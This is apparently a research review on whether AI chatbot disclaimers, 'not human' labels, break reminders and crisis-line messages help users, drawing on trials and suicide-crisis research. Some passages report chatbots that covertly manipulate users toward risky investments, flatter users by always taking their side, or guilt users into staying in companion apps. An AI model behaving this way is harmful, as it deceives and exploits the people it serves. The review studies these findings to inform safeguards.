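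A fixed disclaimer under every reply has most of the features that speed up habituation. It is faint, constant and identical each time, and ignoring it usually has no consequence. Users may not pay it much attention even at first. Akhawe and Felt describe an eye-tracking study in which none of the 16 participants, when browsing normally, looked at the padlock or other browser signs that show whether a connection is secure. Occasional, specific cautions placed next to doubtful claims would probably work better, provided they were usually right.

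A hotline message is more prominent, but a long conversation can repeat it many times within an hour, leaving little time for attention to recover. A user who returns the next day may notice it again. If a chatbot ends every answer about headaches or sleep with advice to see a professional, a user may skip even the first crisis referral because it appears in the same place and sounds the same. False alarms from a crisis detector would make this worse. The browser experiments suggest that the referral should look different from routine advice and give the user a different way to respond, such as a button that places the call.

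Varying a warning's design can help only people who have stopped noticing it, not those who read the phone number every time but cannot or will not call. To tell the two groups apart, a company would need to know whether users saw the warning as well as whether they acted on it.

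## What AI disclaimers and "not human" reminders do to users

Experiments on AI disclaimers usually show each person the message only a few times, so people have little chance to get used to it. Even so, the standard notice that an AI system can make mistakes has had weak and inconsistent effects on what people do. Labels saying a chatbot is not human have had even less effect, but the experiments on those labels used short conversations and did not specifically examine the lonely or attached users legislators have in mind.

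### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a familiar warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases, each written so that two diagnoses were plausible, and chose one diagnosis per case. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

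Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of students switch without the warning, that interval corresponds to a switching rate of about 8% to 32% with it. The trial found no effect, but it was too small to rule out a large one in either direction.

The students were also a poor group for detecting an effect, because they already discounted the advice. Researchers measure this as the weight of advice, which is 0 if people ignore an adviser and 1 if they adopt the advice completely. The students averaged 0.15, half the 0.30 found in earlier experiments on advice-taking. A warning can hardly reduce reliance that is already so low, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students were near a "behavioural floor". Reliance could drop much more in a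 patient who follows a chatbot's advice most of the time, but the trial cannot show how such a patient would respond. It also cannot show whether the warning helped students reject bad advice specifically, since both diagnoses were defensible.

Qualified doctors may be easier to sway than Kıyak's students. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered questions alone and then with a model's help. When a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. There was far more over-reliance for a warning to correct in this group than among the students.

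*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study, found that a disclaimer's position had no statistically significant effect on how much readers said it influenced them. The 52 participants read short texts about finance, medicine and AI, and rated the disclaimer's influence from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.23 for a disclaimer in ordinary type at the end, 3.40 for bold type at the end and 3.26 for a banner at the top.

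But texts with no disclaimer scored 3.12. A missing disclaimer cannot have influenced anyone, so the ratings must partly reflect something else, such as general caution or a habit of choosing the middle of the scale. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether a disclaimer's position matters. Its written comments are more useful. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

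### Rejecting bad advice without losing good advice

A disclaimer that makes people trust a chatbot less can leave them worse off. Suppose a user and a chatbot disagree on 100 questions, and the chatbot is right on 70 of them and the user on 30. A user who always follows the chatbot gets 70 right. If a disclaimer leads the user to reject 20 of the chatbot's answers at random, they lose 14 correct answers and gain six on average, which lowers the total to 62. If the 20 rejected answers instead include 15 of the chatbot's errors and only five of its correct answers, the total rises to 80. Researchers call this second result appropriate reliance.

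In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 online participants to solve two logic problems from a law school admissions test and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. Some saw a standing disclaimer that urged them to verify the advice. Others saw highlighting on the words with the greatest model uncertainty, or advice that left them to work out the final answer.

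All three approaches tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic problems. This is a better result for disclaimers than Kıyak's, perhaps because readers can check a logical argument line by line, unlike an estimate of hidden beans. Many health questions are also hard for laypeople to check.

More detailed warnings do lower trust. In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card stayed on screen for at least five seconds, and participants rated its importance. Some cards described risks specific to health, and some explained how the technology produces errors. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect,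 and the health-specific cards lowered it further.

Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Participants who knew more about AI gained confidence compared with similar people who saw only the disclaimer, but those who disliked analytical thinking lost some. Whatever they had read, people still preferred chatbots to web searches for emotional companionship. The experiment compared the cards with a generic disclaimer, so it measured what the cards added to the disclaimer, not the effect of the disclaimer itself. Reading and rating the cards also took effort that few companies would demand of users before every conversation.

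Education before use may help people distinguish risky questions from harmless ones. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. A control group saw neither. Among the 592 people analysed, the average rated likelihood of asking ChatGPT in higher-risk situations was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. The lessons made no difference for lower-risk situations, so they evidently did not just reduce trust in ChatGPT across the board. The trial measured intentions, though, and a person who plans to see a doctor about chest pain may act differently when it happens.

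*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), separates three things a disclaimer might change: whether users suspect an error, check the answer, or rely on it. Nearly all the studies they found measured reliance, and few measured suspicion or checking directly. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence for them is limited.

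The review also favours citing sources, because a link may help users who open it to check an answer more easily. But a citation may mislead users who treat its presence as proof. In the experiment with doctors, those who had been right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it lacked a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing disclaimers, AI models were producing fewer of them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each model every question three times. They counted the answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one.

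| Release year | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo only | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and others | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

The baseline disclaimer rate comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly reflects its answers about mental health. It gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of those answers, which made up about three-fifths of all its disclaimers, but in only 13.7% of answers about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none on any subject, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only in answers about symptoms and treatment, not mental health.

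Sharma and colleagues also report that the disclaimer rate for questions about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, and the simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. For text questions, the results for individual models do match the reported averages.

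The researchers deliberately did not count advice to see a doctor, so the fall does not mean that chatbots stopped giving it. They also sent their questions through the companies' developer interfaces, so any standing notice in a consumer app would not have appeared. The testing ended in April 2025, and companies have since replaced all of these models.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the question. The trials offer little support for repeating the same sentence in every answer, so the adaptation is the more valuable part of the proposal. The models rarely gave disclaimers in the emergency category, where "call an ambulance now" would be far more useful than "I am not a doctor".

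### The case for not-human reminders

Supporters of "not human" reminders think people grow attached to chatbots partly because they treat them as people. They expect that reminding users a chatbot is a machine will make it seem less human, weaken the attachment, and leave more room for friends and family. New York and California already require such reminders for some chatbots.

Some evidence supports the early steps of this argument. Descriptions of a chatbot can change how people see it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that calling language models companions affected which mental capacities people attributed to them. Seeing a chatbot as human also seems to go with being influenced by it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular companion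 chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 of them finished.

People who started out wanting more company tended to attribute more human qualities, such as feelings and consciousness, to Replika. Those who humanised it more also reported a larger effect on their dealings with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.52. In the researchers' statistical model, humanising accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and the reported social effect.

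The trial does not show that reminders would protect anyone, because no group received them. It assigned people to Replika at random but could not assign them to humanise it, so some other trait might explain both the humanising and the social effect. People who humanised Replika more also described its effect on their relationships as more helpful. A reminder that succeeded in making them humanise it less might therefore have taken away something they valued.

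The trial also found less harm than the debate might suggest. Replika users became no lonelier than people who played word games, and their social health was no worse. The 31 Replika users whom the researchers classed as psychologically vulnerable reported no greater social effects than the other 47. However, three weeks of paid daily chats may not resemble a relationship that someone chose and kept up for a year.

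### The objection from isolation

The main objection to compulsory reminders is that they may be useless for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and may harm some of them. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University made this argument in a February 2026 opinion paper. They drew on related research and did not test reminders themselves.

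According to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion is artificial and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so cannot judge them or gossip. Since confiding in someone tends to deepen attachment, a reminder might strengthen the bond. It might also hurt a person who feels that only the chatbot supports them, because they may take it as proof that they are alone. The two researchers fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could worsen suicidal thoughts in a user who longs to join the companion in its world.

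In an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Campos-Castillo called for research into the wording and timing of reminders. New York's law requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion cannot feel human emotion. According to Campos-Castillo, the same reminder might be harmless during a chat about homework but painful during one about loneliness.

The claim that people confide more in a machine is open to doubt. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots and disclosed more to the one introduced as human. If that result holds more widely, a reminder might reduce confiding, as its supporters hope. But the experiment was tiny, and people who have used a companion chatbot for months may behave differently from strangers in a laboratory.

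Users' own accounts support the worry about distress. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that confiding in an AI companion made some people more aware that nobody in their lives offered comparable support. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of companion use among teenagers, some users reported feeling guilty about leaving the chatbot or seeing people offline. These accounts show that companionship and sadness can occur together, but they can't show that a reminder would make the sadness worse.

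### Experiments with identity labels

Two large experiments in 2026 tested labels that identify a chatbot as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both identifying the content as AI-generated. For the rest, the card also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

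For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. The researchers compared no label with three banners. One read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The other two warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these added that this could damage relationships and well-being.

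| Experiment | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None | Opinions moved 12.6 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side |
| | AI label | 13.1 points |
| | AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | "AI, not human" | No detectable change from no label on any measure |
| | Warnings about flattery | Slightly less trust, but no clear change in whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends |

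People noticed and understood the identity labels, but the labels failed because people learned nothing new from them. Nearly 98% of those who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label remembered it afterwards, but 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew that they had talked to an AI. The label therefore gave them no reason to act differently.

These results support the first half of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objection, at least for adults in a short conversation. They leave the second half open, because neither experiment measured loneliness or tested how repeated reminders affect an established attachment. The closest evidence is that the "not human" banner did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and that the AI label did not make people feel meaningfully colder towards the chatbot. These findings slightly weaken both the hope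 that reminders will loosen attachments and the concern that they will hurt users.

A reminder could still inform the few people who do not know they are talking to an AI. These might include young children and people whom a company has led to believe that a human is answering. For them, a clear statement at the start matters more than repeated reminders.

Warning people about a chatbot's aims had more effect than reminding them that it was an AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing warnings that pointed out manipulation as it happened. The 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about savings towards risky investments. Among participants who got no warnings, beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 in the chatbot's direction. Other participants got a compulsory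 notice after the third reply, then tags on manipulative replies and explanations they could open. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points, 78% less.

The method is not ready for ordinary products. The tags relied on the chatbot's own plan, which recorded the tactic it had chosen for each reply. When Smith and colleagues used a language model to look for manipulation in the text alone, its judgments hardly agreed with those of human reviewers, who agreed only moderately with one another.

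It is unclear why these disclosures worked when the warnings about flattery did not. Users who saw the flattery banners read what the chatbot *may* do and had to decide for themselves whether it was happening to them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people readily believe a bias affects others but not themselves. Flattery also feels good, and the banners did not reduce that feeling. Companion chatbots appeal to users in much the same way, so warnings about them may have the same problem.

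### Break reminders

None of the experiments above tested a break reminder. The case for such reminders depends on long sessions being harmful, and the evidence for that is thin. Guingrich and Graziano describe a four-week study of 981 people in which those who spent longer with ChatGPT reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. The associations were small, and lonelier people may have chatted for longer.

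Most people may not need break reminders. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, 22% of the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had used Replika again, while 62% of the other group had gone back to their word games. Six of the 65 chatbot users who responded were still using Replika. Break reminders have to work on that minority, who also have the strongest wish to continue.

They will also see it most often. Suppose someone talks to a companion for four hours every night and the app suggests a break every hour. In the three-week field experiment, 26 exposures to fixed app-store warnings halved the odds of a refusal. If the reminder's effect faded at the same rate, it would halve within a week. At one reminder every three hours, the same decline would take nearly four weeks. Real rates could be quite different, but showing a reminder more often does not necessarily make it a stronger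 safeguard.

A companion app may also undermine its own reminders. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotionally manipulative messages when users said goodbye. The messages appealed to guilt or fear of missing out, and they increased engagement. A user who accepts a suggested break in such an app may then be urged to stay. Removing these messages would be a behavioural safeguard, and probably a better one than adding another reminder.

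Gambling sites and phones offer partial models for AI reminders. A pop-up on an online slot machine can show how long a player has been playing and how much they have lost, which they may not have tracked. A screen-time prompt can enforce a limit that the user set earlier, in a calmer mood. Both are more informative than a general suggestion to take a break, though users can often dismiss them with a tap. The comparison is limited because a lonely person who stops chatting may lose their only company that evening, whereas a gambler saves money by stopping.

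A timed reminder can also interrupt a distressed user who has just begun to explain what is wrong. An enforced pause at that point would be worse, because the user could not dismiss it.

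## How acute crisis impairs the ability to act on a warning

People in acute crisis can usually read a warning. They tend to have trouble afterwards, when they must believe that it applies to them, weigh it against what they feel, and act on it. Stress, suicidal crisis, drunkenness, psychosis and mania each disrupt these steps somewhat differently.

### The four abilities

Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso divided decision-making capacity into four abilities and published an early version of this division in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). In *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007), Appelbaum suggests questions that doctors can use to test each ability. The questions concern medical treatment but are easy to adapt to a hotline message.

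Suppose a woman tells a chatbot late at night that her family would be better off without her, and it gives her the number of a crisis line. Someone then asks her about the message.

| Ability | What it requires | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasping the information | "It's a number I can call, and someone will talk to me." |
| Appreciation | Accepting that it applies to one's own situation | "That's for people who can still be helped. I'm not ill, I'm just a burden." |
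| Reasoning | Comparing the options and giving reasons | "There's nothing to compare. Calling wouldn't change anything." |
| Expressing a choice | Stating a clear decision | "I'm not going to call." |

She understands the message and expresses a clear choice, but she does not appreciate her situation, and she reasons from that mistake. Asking her only to repeat the message would not reveal the problem. In the stage model of warnings, she completes the attention and comprehension stages but not the belief stage.

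Her refusal alone does not show that she lacks capacity. Appelbaum stresses patients' right to make unreasonable choices, so doctors should examine how a person reaches a decision, not whether they themselves agree with it. A woman who had called the line before, found it unhelpful and preferred to call her sister might have all four abilities intact and still refuse.

The four abilities that make up capacity also don't include acting on a decision, so they are only part of what a user needs to follow a warning. Someone can decide to call for help and then be too frightened, drunk or exhausted to do it.

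### Acute stress

*The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants to compare stressed and unstressed people. The table gives the results in standard deviations. The last column shows where the average stressed person would rank among 100 unstressed people, with 100 as the best, if scores follow a bell curve.

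| Mental skill | Effect of stress | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Holding information in mind (working memory) | −0.20 | 42 |
| The same, on demanding tasks | −0.30 | 38 |
| Switching between rules or ways of thinking | −0.30 | 38 |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | 42 |
| Holding back an automatic action | +0.30 | 62 |

A user acting on a hotline message has to shift their attention away from what is upsetting them and keep a short plan in memory while carrying it out. Stress makes both harder. The effects are modest, though, and on easy memory tasks the impairment was too small to distinguish from zero. A message with one number and one instruction should therefore be easier to act on under stress than a paragraph listing several services and their opening hours.

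Some of these results are firmer than others. The switching figure comes from only six studies with 280 participants. In a commentary, Dang (2017) argued that the team had miscategorized many of the inhibition tasks, which would undermine the last two rows. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had little support. None of this affects the working memory finding, which is based on 34 studies.

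Laboratory stress is also milder than a real emergency. Studies that used more severe stress found greater memory impairment, so the averages may understate the effect on a person in crisis.

### Suicidal crisis

Many theorists say that thinking narrows when people feel suicidal. *A Novel Therapy for People Who Attempt Suicide* describes a mind fixed on a quick way out of unbearable pain, with other plans and goals out of focus. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt and asked what they had been thinking about beforehand. The patients mostly recalled thinking about their lives, partners or families, and only one recalled trying to solve a problem.

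Hopelessness makes a referral harder to believe. According to *On mental pain and suicide risk in modern psychiatry*, suicidal people often feel they have exhausted every option. The woman in the example reasons this way. Some researchers have proposed a "suicide crisis syndrome", which *Entrapment as a mediator of suicide crises* describes as a feeling of being trapped, together with intense distress, agitation, loss of control over one's thoughts and withdrawal from other people. This withdrawal makes a crisis referral even harder to follow.

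Some people also become detached from themselves or their surroundings, which psychiatrists call dissociation. *Fluctuations of dissociation and inner tension during inpatient dialectical behavior therapy* reports that patients felt more detached and more tense on days when their suicidal thoughts were stronger. A user who feels numb or unreal may not take in a warning at all.

Experiments on decision-making partly support this. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players make 100 choices, winning or losing money each time, and have to learn which options lose more than they win. *Prefrontal activation in suicide attempters during decision making with emotional feedback* cites several studies in which people with a past suicide attempt played worse than other patients, mostly in the later rounds, when players have had time to learn the risks. People who had suicidal thoughts but had not attempted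 suicide did not show the same impairment.

*Risk, reward, and suicide*, a newer study, complicates this. It compared 49 depressed patients who had attempted suicide with 34 patients who had not and 49 healthy people. Both patient groups did worse than the healthy group on the gambling task, so some of the difficulty may come from mood disorders in general. But on a simpler test, which required participants to press a button for some signals and hold back for others, the patients who had attempted suicide wrongly pressed the button more often than either of the other groups.

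Only one study here tested the four abilities directly. In *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023) interviewed 60 people in hospital with depression, 33 of whom had attempted suicide at some point in their lives. Of all 60 patients, 60% scored below the usual cut-off for understanding, 53% for reasoning and 30% for appreciation. Patients with a past attempt scored lower on all four abilities. They were also more depressed, but after the researchers adjusted for this, a past attempt was still associated with poorer appreciation, reasoning and expression of a choice.

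Patients in Olié's sample most often failed at understanding, whereas the woman in the example understands the warning. The difference may be that Olié's patients had to absorb an explanation of their illness and the risks and benefits of each treatment, which is far more than a sentence with a phone number. The sample was also small and, like the gambling studies, grouped people by their history, which may go back years. None of these researchers tested anyone in the hour before an attempt, so the evidence on that hour comes from theory and from what survivors remember.

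### Alcohol

Alcohol narrows attention to a person's present feelings and surroundings, according to Conner and Bagge (2019), in *Suicidal Behavior*. It can also increase distress, aggression and impulsiveness. A drunk user may see and understand a crisis message but be much less motivated to follow it, because the reasons for doing so mostly concern the future, such as how they might feel tomorrow. In larger amounts, alcohol also makes it physically harder to find a phone and explain the problem.

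Researchers have estimated the risk of a suicide attempt after drinking by comparing people's drinking shortly before an attempt with their own drinking at a calmer time, or with that of similar people. In a pooled analysis that Conner and Bagge describe, the odds of an attempt were 2.7 times higher after light drinking and 37 times higher after heavy drinking, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 80. *Suicide Risk in Alcohol Use Disorders* cites another analysis, of seven studies, in which the odds were about seven times higher after any drinking.

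Alcohol does not cause all of this extra risk. Between a quarter and a third of people who drank before an attempt said they drank because they already intended to make it. But Conner and Bagge also cite an hour-by-hour study of the day before an attempt, in which drinking in one hour was associated with stronger suicidal thoughts in the next. Other research links drinking to a faster move from impulse to action, which leaves less time for any message to help.

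Hospitals treat this impairment as temporary. Emergency staff commonly keep a drunk, suicidal patient until the alcohol has worn off, and only then assess the risk and consider sending the patient home.

### Psychosis and mania

A man believes that his neighbours are poisoning his water. A chatbot tells him that it has no evidence of this and suggests that he talk to his doctor. He reads the reply carefully and could repeat it the next day, but he fits the advice into his delusion and concludes that the doctor must be working with the neighbours.

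Appelbaum names delusions and extreme denial as the most common reasons patients fail to appreciate their situation. English judges seem to reason similarly. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* sorted the explanations judges gave for their rulings under the Mental Capacity Act, and the largest category concerned whether people could apply information to themselves. Judges often linked this kind of failure to delusions. They also explained some rulings by saying that the person could not think flexibly about evidence against their beliefs. A disclaimer that the chatbot may be wrong is evidence of this sort, so a user in psychosis may discount it.

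Psychosis can affect understanding and reasoning as well as belief. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues, 2020) covered 11 reviews. One found that people with more severe psychotic symptoms tended to have poorer understanding (a correlation of −0.45), reasoning (−0.31) and appreciation (−0.23). Severity was thus most strongly linked to trouble taking in information. Another review found that in gambling tasks, people with psychosis gave more weight to rewards and less to losses than healthy people did.

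There is less evidence on mania. Appelbaum writes that people with active symptoms of bipolar disorder may be about as impaired as people with schizophrenia. One of the reviews in Calcedo-Barba's collection found that among patients with psychotic or bipolar disorders, those who recognised they were ill were mostly the same people who could make competent decisions about treatment. Since people in mania often don't think they are ill, they too are likely not to believe a warning.

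### How quickly suicidal crises develop

Of the 82 patients whom Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed, 47.6% said they attempted suicide within ten minutes of their first suicidal thought of that episode, and 74.4% said they did so within ten minutes of deciding to. A smaller group described suicidal thoughts lasting a day or longer. People whose crisis lasted more than ten minutes had been more intent on dying. Those who acted quickly were no more likely to have impulsive personalities.

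Other interview studies found somewhat longer times. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, an Indian study by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, found a median of 30 minutes, and the middle half of the sample reported between five minutes and two hours. Psychosis may shorten the process for some people. *Association between the onset timing of suicidal ideation and the means*, a study of serious attempts by people with schizophrenia, found that hallucinations and delusions were more common when the suicidal thoughts had begun on the day of the attempt.

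All these figures depend on survivors' memories. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that patients may play down or exaggerate what they did, knowingly or not, and that a crisis ending in death may develop differently. They also measured time from the start of the latest episode. Two-thirds of the patients had attempted suicide before, so many had probably had suicidal thoughts well before those ten minutes.

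Surveying people repeatedly relies much less on memory. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. For six weeks, a phone app asked them several times a day how strongly they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to at that moment. On some days it also asked every ten minutes for an hour. The participants completed 20,255 surveys, and periods of stronger suicidal thinking lasted between one and three hours on average.

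The estimate depended heavily on how far apart the surveys were. Based on the widely spaced surveys alone, a severe desire to die lasted an estimated 9.5 hours on average. The estimate was 1.4 hours from the closely spaced surveys and about three hours from all the data together. Six of the 31 people who ever reported a high level of intent did so only in the ten-minute surveys.

The researchers' model assumes that a person's chance of leaving a severe state stays constant from one minute to the next. If the average duration is *m* hours, the share of people whose severe state has continued without a break for *t* hours is then:

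e^(−*t*/*m*)

If the severe state lasts 1.4 hours on average, 49% of people would still be in it after one hour and 6% after four. If it lasts three hours on average, about 71% would still be in it after one hour and 26% after four. These figures show that a person's state can change a lot in an evening, but they are not the odds of being safe, because someone who leaves the severe state may only have moved to a moderate one, and may return.

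A person's current desire to die also helped predict their desire for about the next 20 hours, while current intent predicted later intent for only two or three. A rise in desire tended to come before a rise in intent, and the link was strongest at a gap of two to three hours. Coppersmith and colleagues see that gap as a possible window for intervention. In a much smaller study of ten adolescents, described in *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm*, a stronger desire to die was soon followed by less control over suicidal thoughts, which suggests a risk within that window.

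Deisenhammer and colleagues timed the path to a suicide attempt among people who had made one, whereas Coppersmith and colleagues timed suicidal thoughts and did not record attempts. Nobody yet knows how the rapid swings in suicidal thoughts in the phone surveys relate to what people go on to do.

### Why a diagnosis cannot replace an assessment

It would be a mistake to conclude that people with serious mental illness cannot make decisions. Many can, even in hospital.

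| Group | Share with impaired capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric inpatients deciding about treatment | 29% (median) | Calcedo-Barba and colleagues |
| People with schizophrenia or related psychoses | 52% (median) | Calcedo-Barba and colleagues |
| Patients in psychiatric settings | 45% | Calcedo-Barba and colleagues |
| Patients in other medical settings | 34% | Calcedo-Barba and colleagues |
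| People in hospital with depression | 20–25%, in at least one ability | Appelbaum |
| People in hospital with acute schizophrenia | About 50%, in at least one ability | Appelbaum |

Calcedo-Barba and colleagues conclude that most patients with a severe mental disorder can make rational decisions about their care. That slightly overstates capacity in schizophrenia, where just under half of patients had it in the median study. But the difference in capacity between psychiatric and other medical patients was not statistically significant, and stable outpatients were much closer to people without a psychiatric condition.

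Other figures are higher, but they depend heavily on who gets assessed. According to *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, staff found that 69% of the people with bipolar disorder they assessed lacked capacity. But they recorded assessments for only 11.8% of bipolar admissions, presumably for the patients who worried them. Confirmed cases therefore make up about 8% of all bipolar admissions (0.69 × 0.118), and the true rate could be anywhere above that.

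A diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to whether a user can act on a warning. A user who mentions having schizophrenia may be well and thinking clearly, while someone with no diagnosis who has just lost a job and drunk a bottle of wine may not be thinking clearly. Even doctors miss impairment when they are not looking for it. In one study that Appelbaum cites, up to 48% of 302 acutely ill medical patients were not competent to consent to treatment, and their doctors noticed only about a quarter of these cases.

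Unstructured impressions are also unreliable. When five doctors judged patients' competence from recorded interviews, they agreed hardly more often than by chance, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In related research, doctors given specific legal standards scored 0.46. Judging competence is difficult partly because, as *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* explains, each ability varies by degree while the final judgement is yes or no, so someone has to decide where to draw the line.

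The law generally sets a low threshold for decision-making capacity. Most jurisdictions assume that adults can decide for themselves unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*. Appelbaum argues that only people at the very bottom of the range of ability should count as incompetent, though in practice doctors and courts require more ability when a decision could have grave consequences. By that standard, a person needs very little capacity to accept a call from a counsellor, but considerably more to refuse help when their life is in danger.

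The presumption extends to suicidal people. *Suicide risk assessment* describes a proposal under which clinicians could override a patient's wishes only if the patient lacked capacity, however high the risk of suicide. The proposal's supporters would see forcing help on a competent adult as paternalism.

Suicidal people are also often ambivalent, so a message may still influence them. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* reports interviews with 15 people who had survived an attempt. Twelve described the decision as sudden, and the interviews suggest they had not settled their doubts before making it. One said the doubts had been "not resolved, just … silenced".

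Of the 82 patients in the Innsbruck study, 80 said they could have contacted another person between the first thought and the attempt, and 63 did, usually by phone. Sixteen told the other person that they wished to die, and 25 felt they had given at least a hint. They mostly spoke to partners, relatives and friends, and seldom to professionals, whom many people are reluctant to contact. These patients could use a phone and hold a conversation minutes before an attempt, so the obstacle for many was probably belief or motivation rather than the practical steps. The study leaves out anyone whose call prevented an attempt, because they never became a patient.

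### When information should arrive

An acute crisis impairs some abilities and hinders some tasks more than others, and it usually passes. The best time for a chatbot to give most information, including about crisis lines, is therefore before a crisis, when a user can ask questions, compare services and decide whom they would want to call. Calcedo-Barba and colleagues report that people with psychosis can describe the early signs of a relapse and choose in advance what should happen. Such planning cut compulsory hospital treatment by about 40% over 15 to 18 months.

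If a crisis is building, the message should come when the user first expresses a wish to die, without waiting for a stated plan, because the phone surveys suggest that intent often follows within a few hours. At that point the user needs one simple step, since stress hardly affects easy memory tasks. Appelbaum also suggests bringing in a trusted person when a patient is too afraid to take in information, so "call your sister" may work for someone who wouldn't call a stranger.

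A user's refusal of help should not count as final. Doctors who suspect incapacity try to assess the patient at least twice, at different times, because the result can change. A chatbot can likewise offer the same help again a few hours later or the next morning.

Timing a warning better helps least when a crisis lasts only ten minutes. The user has almost no time to read and weigh anything new, and depends on plans made earlier, other people, and anything that slows the user down.

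## When a warning is an adequate safeguard

A warning helps most when it tells a calm person something they don't know and can easily act on. Safety engineers and American courts reached much the same view long before chatbots existed. Both treat a warning as an addition to a safe design, or as a fallback where no safer design is practical.

### The hierarchy of hazard control

Engineers rank safety measures by how well they generally work. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, has five levels. A factory that uses a toxic solvent should first try to do without it (elimination), then try a milder one (substitution), then enclose or ventilate the process (engineering controls). Rules and training (administrative controls) come next, followed by gloves and masks (personal protective equipment). Warning signs usually count as administrative controls.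 Product designers often shorten the list to three steps: remove the hazard, guard against it, and warn about whatever is left.

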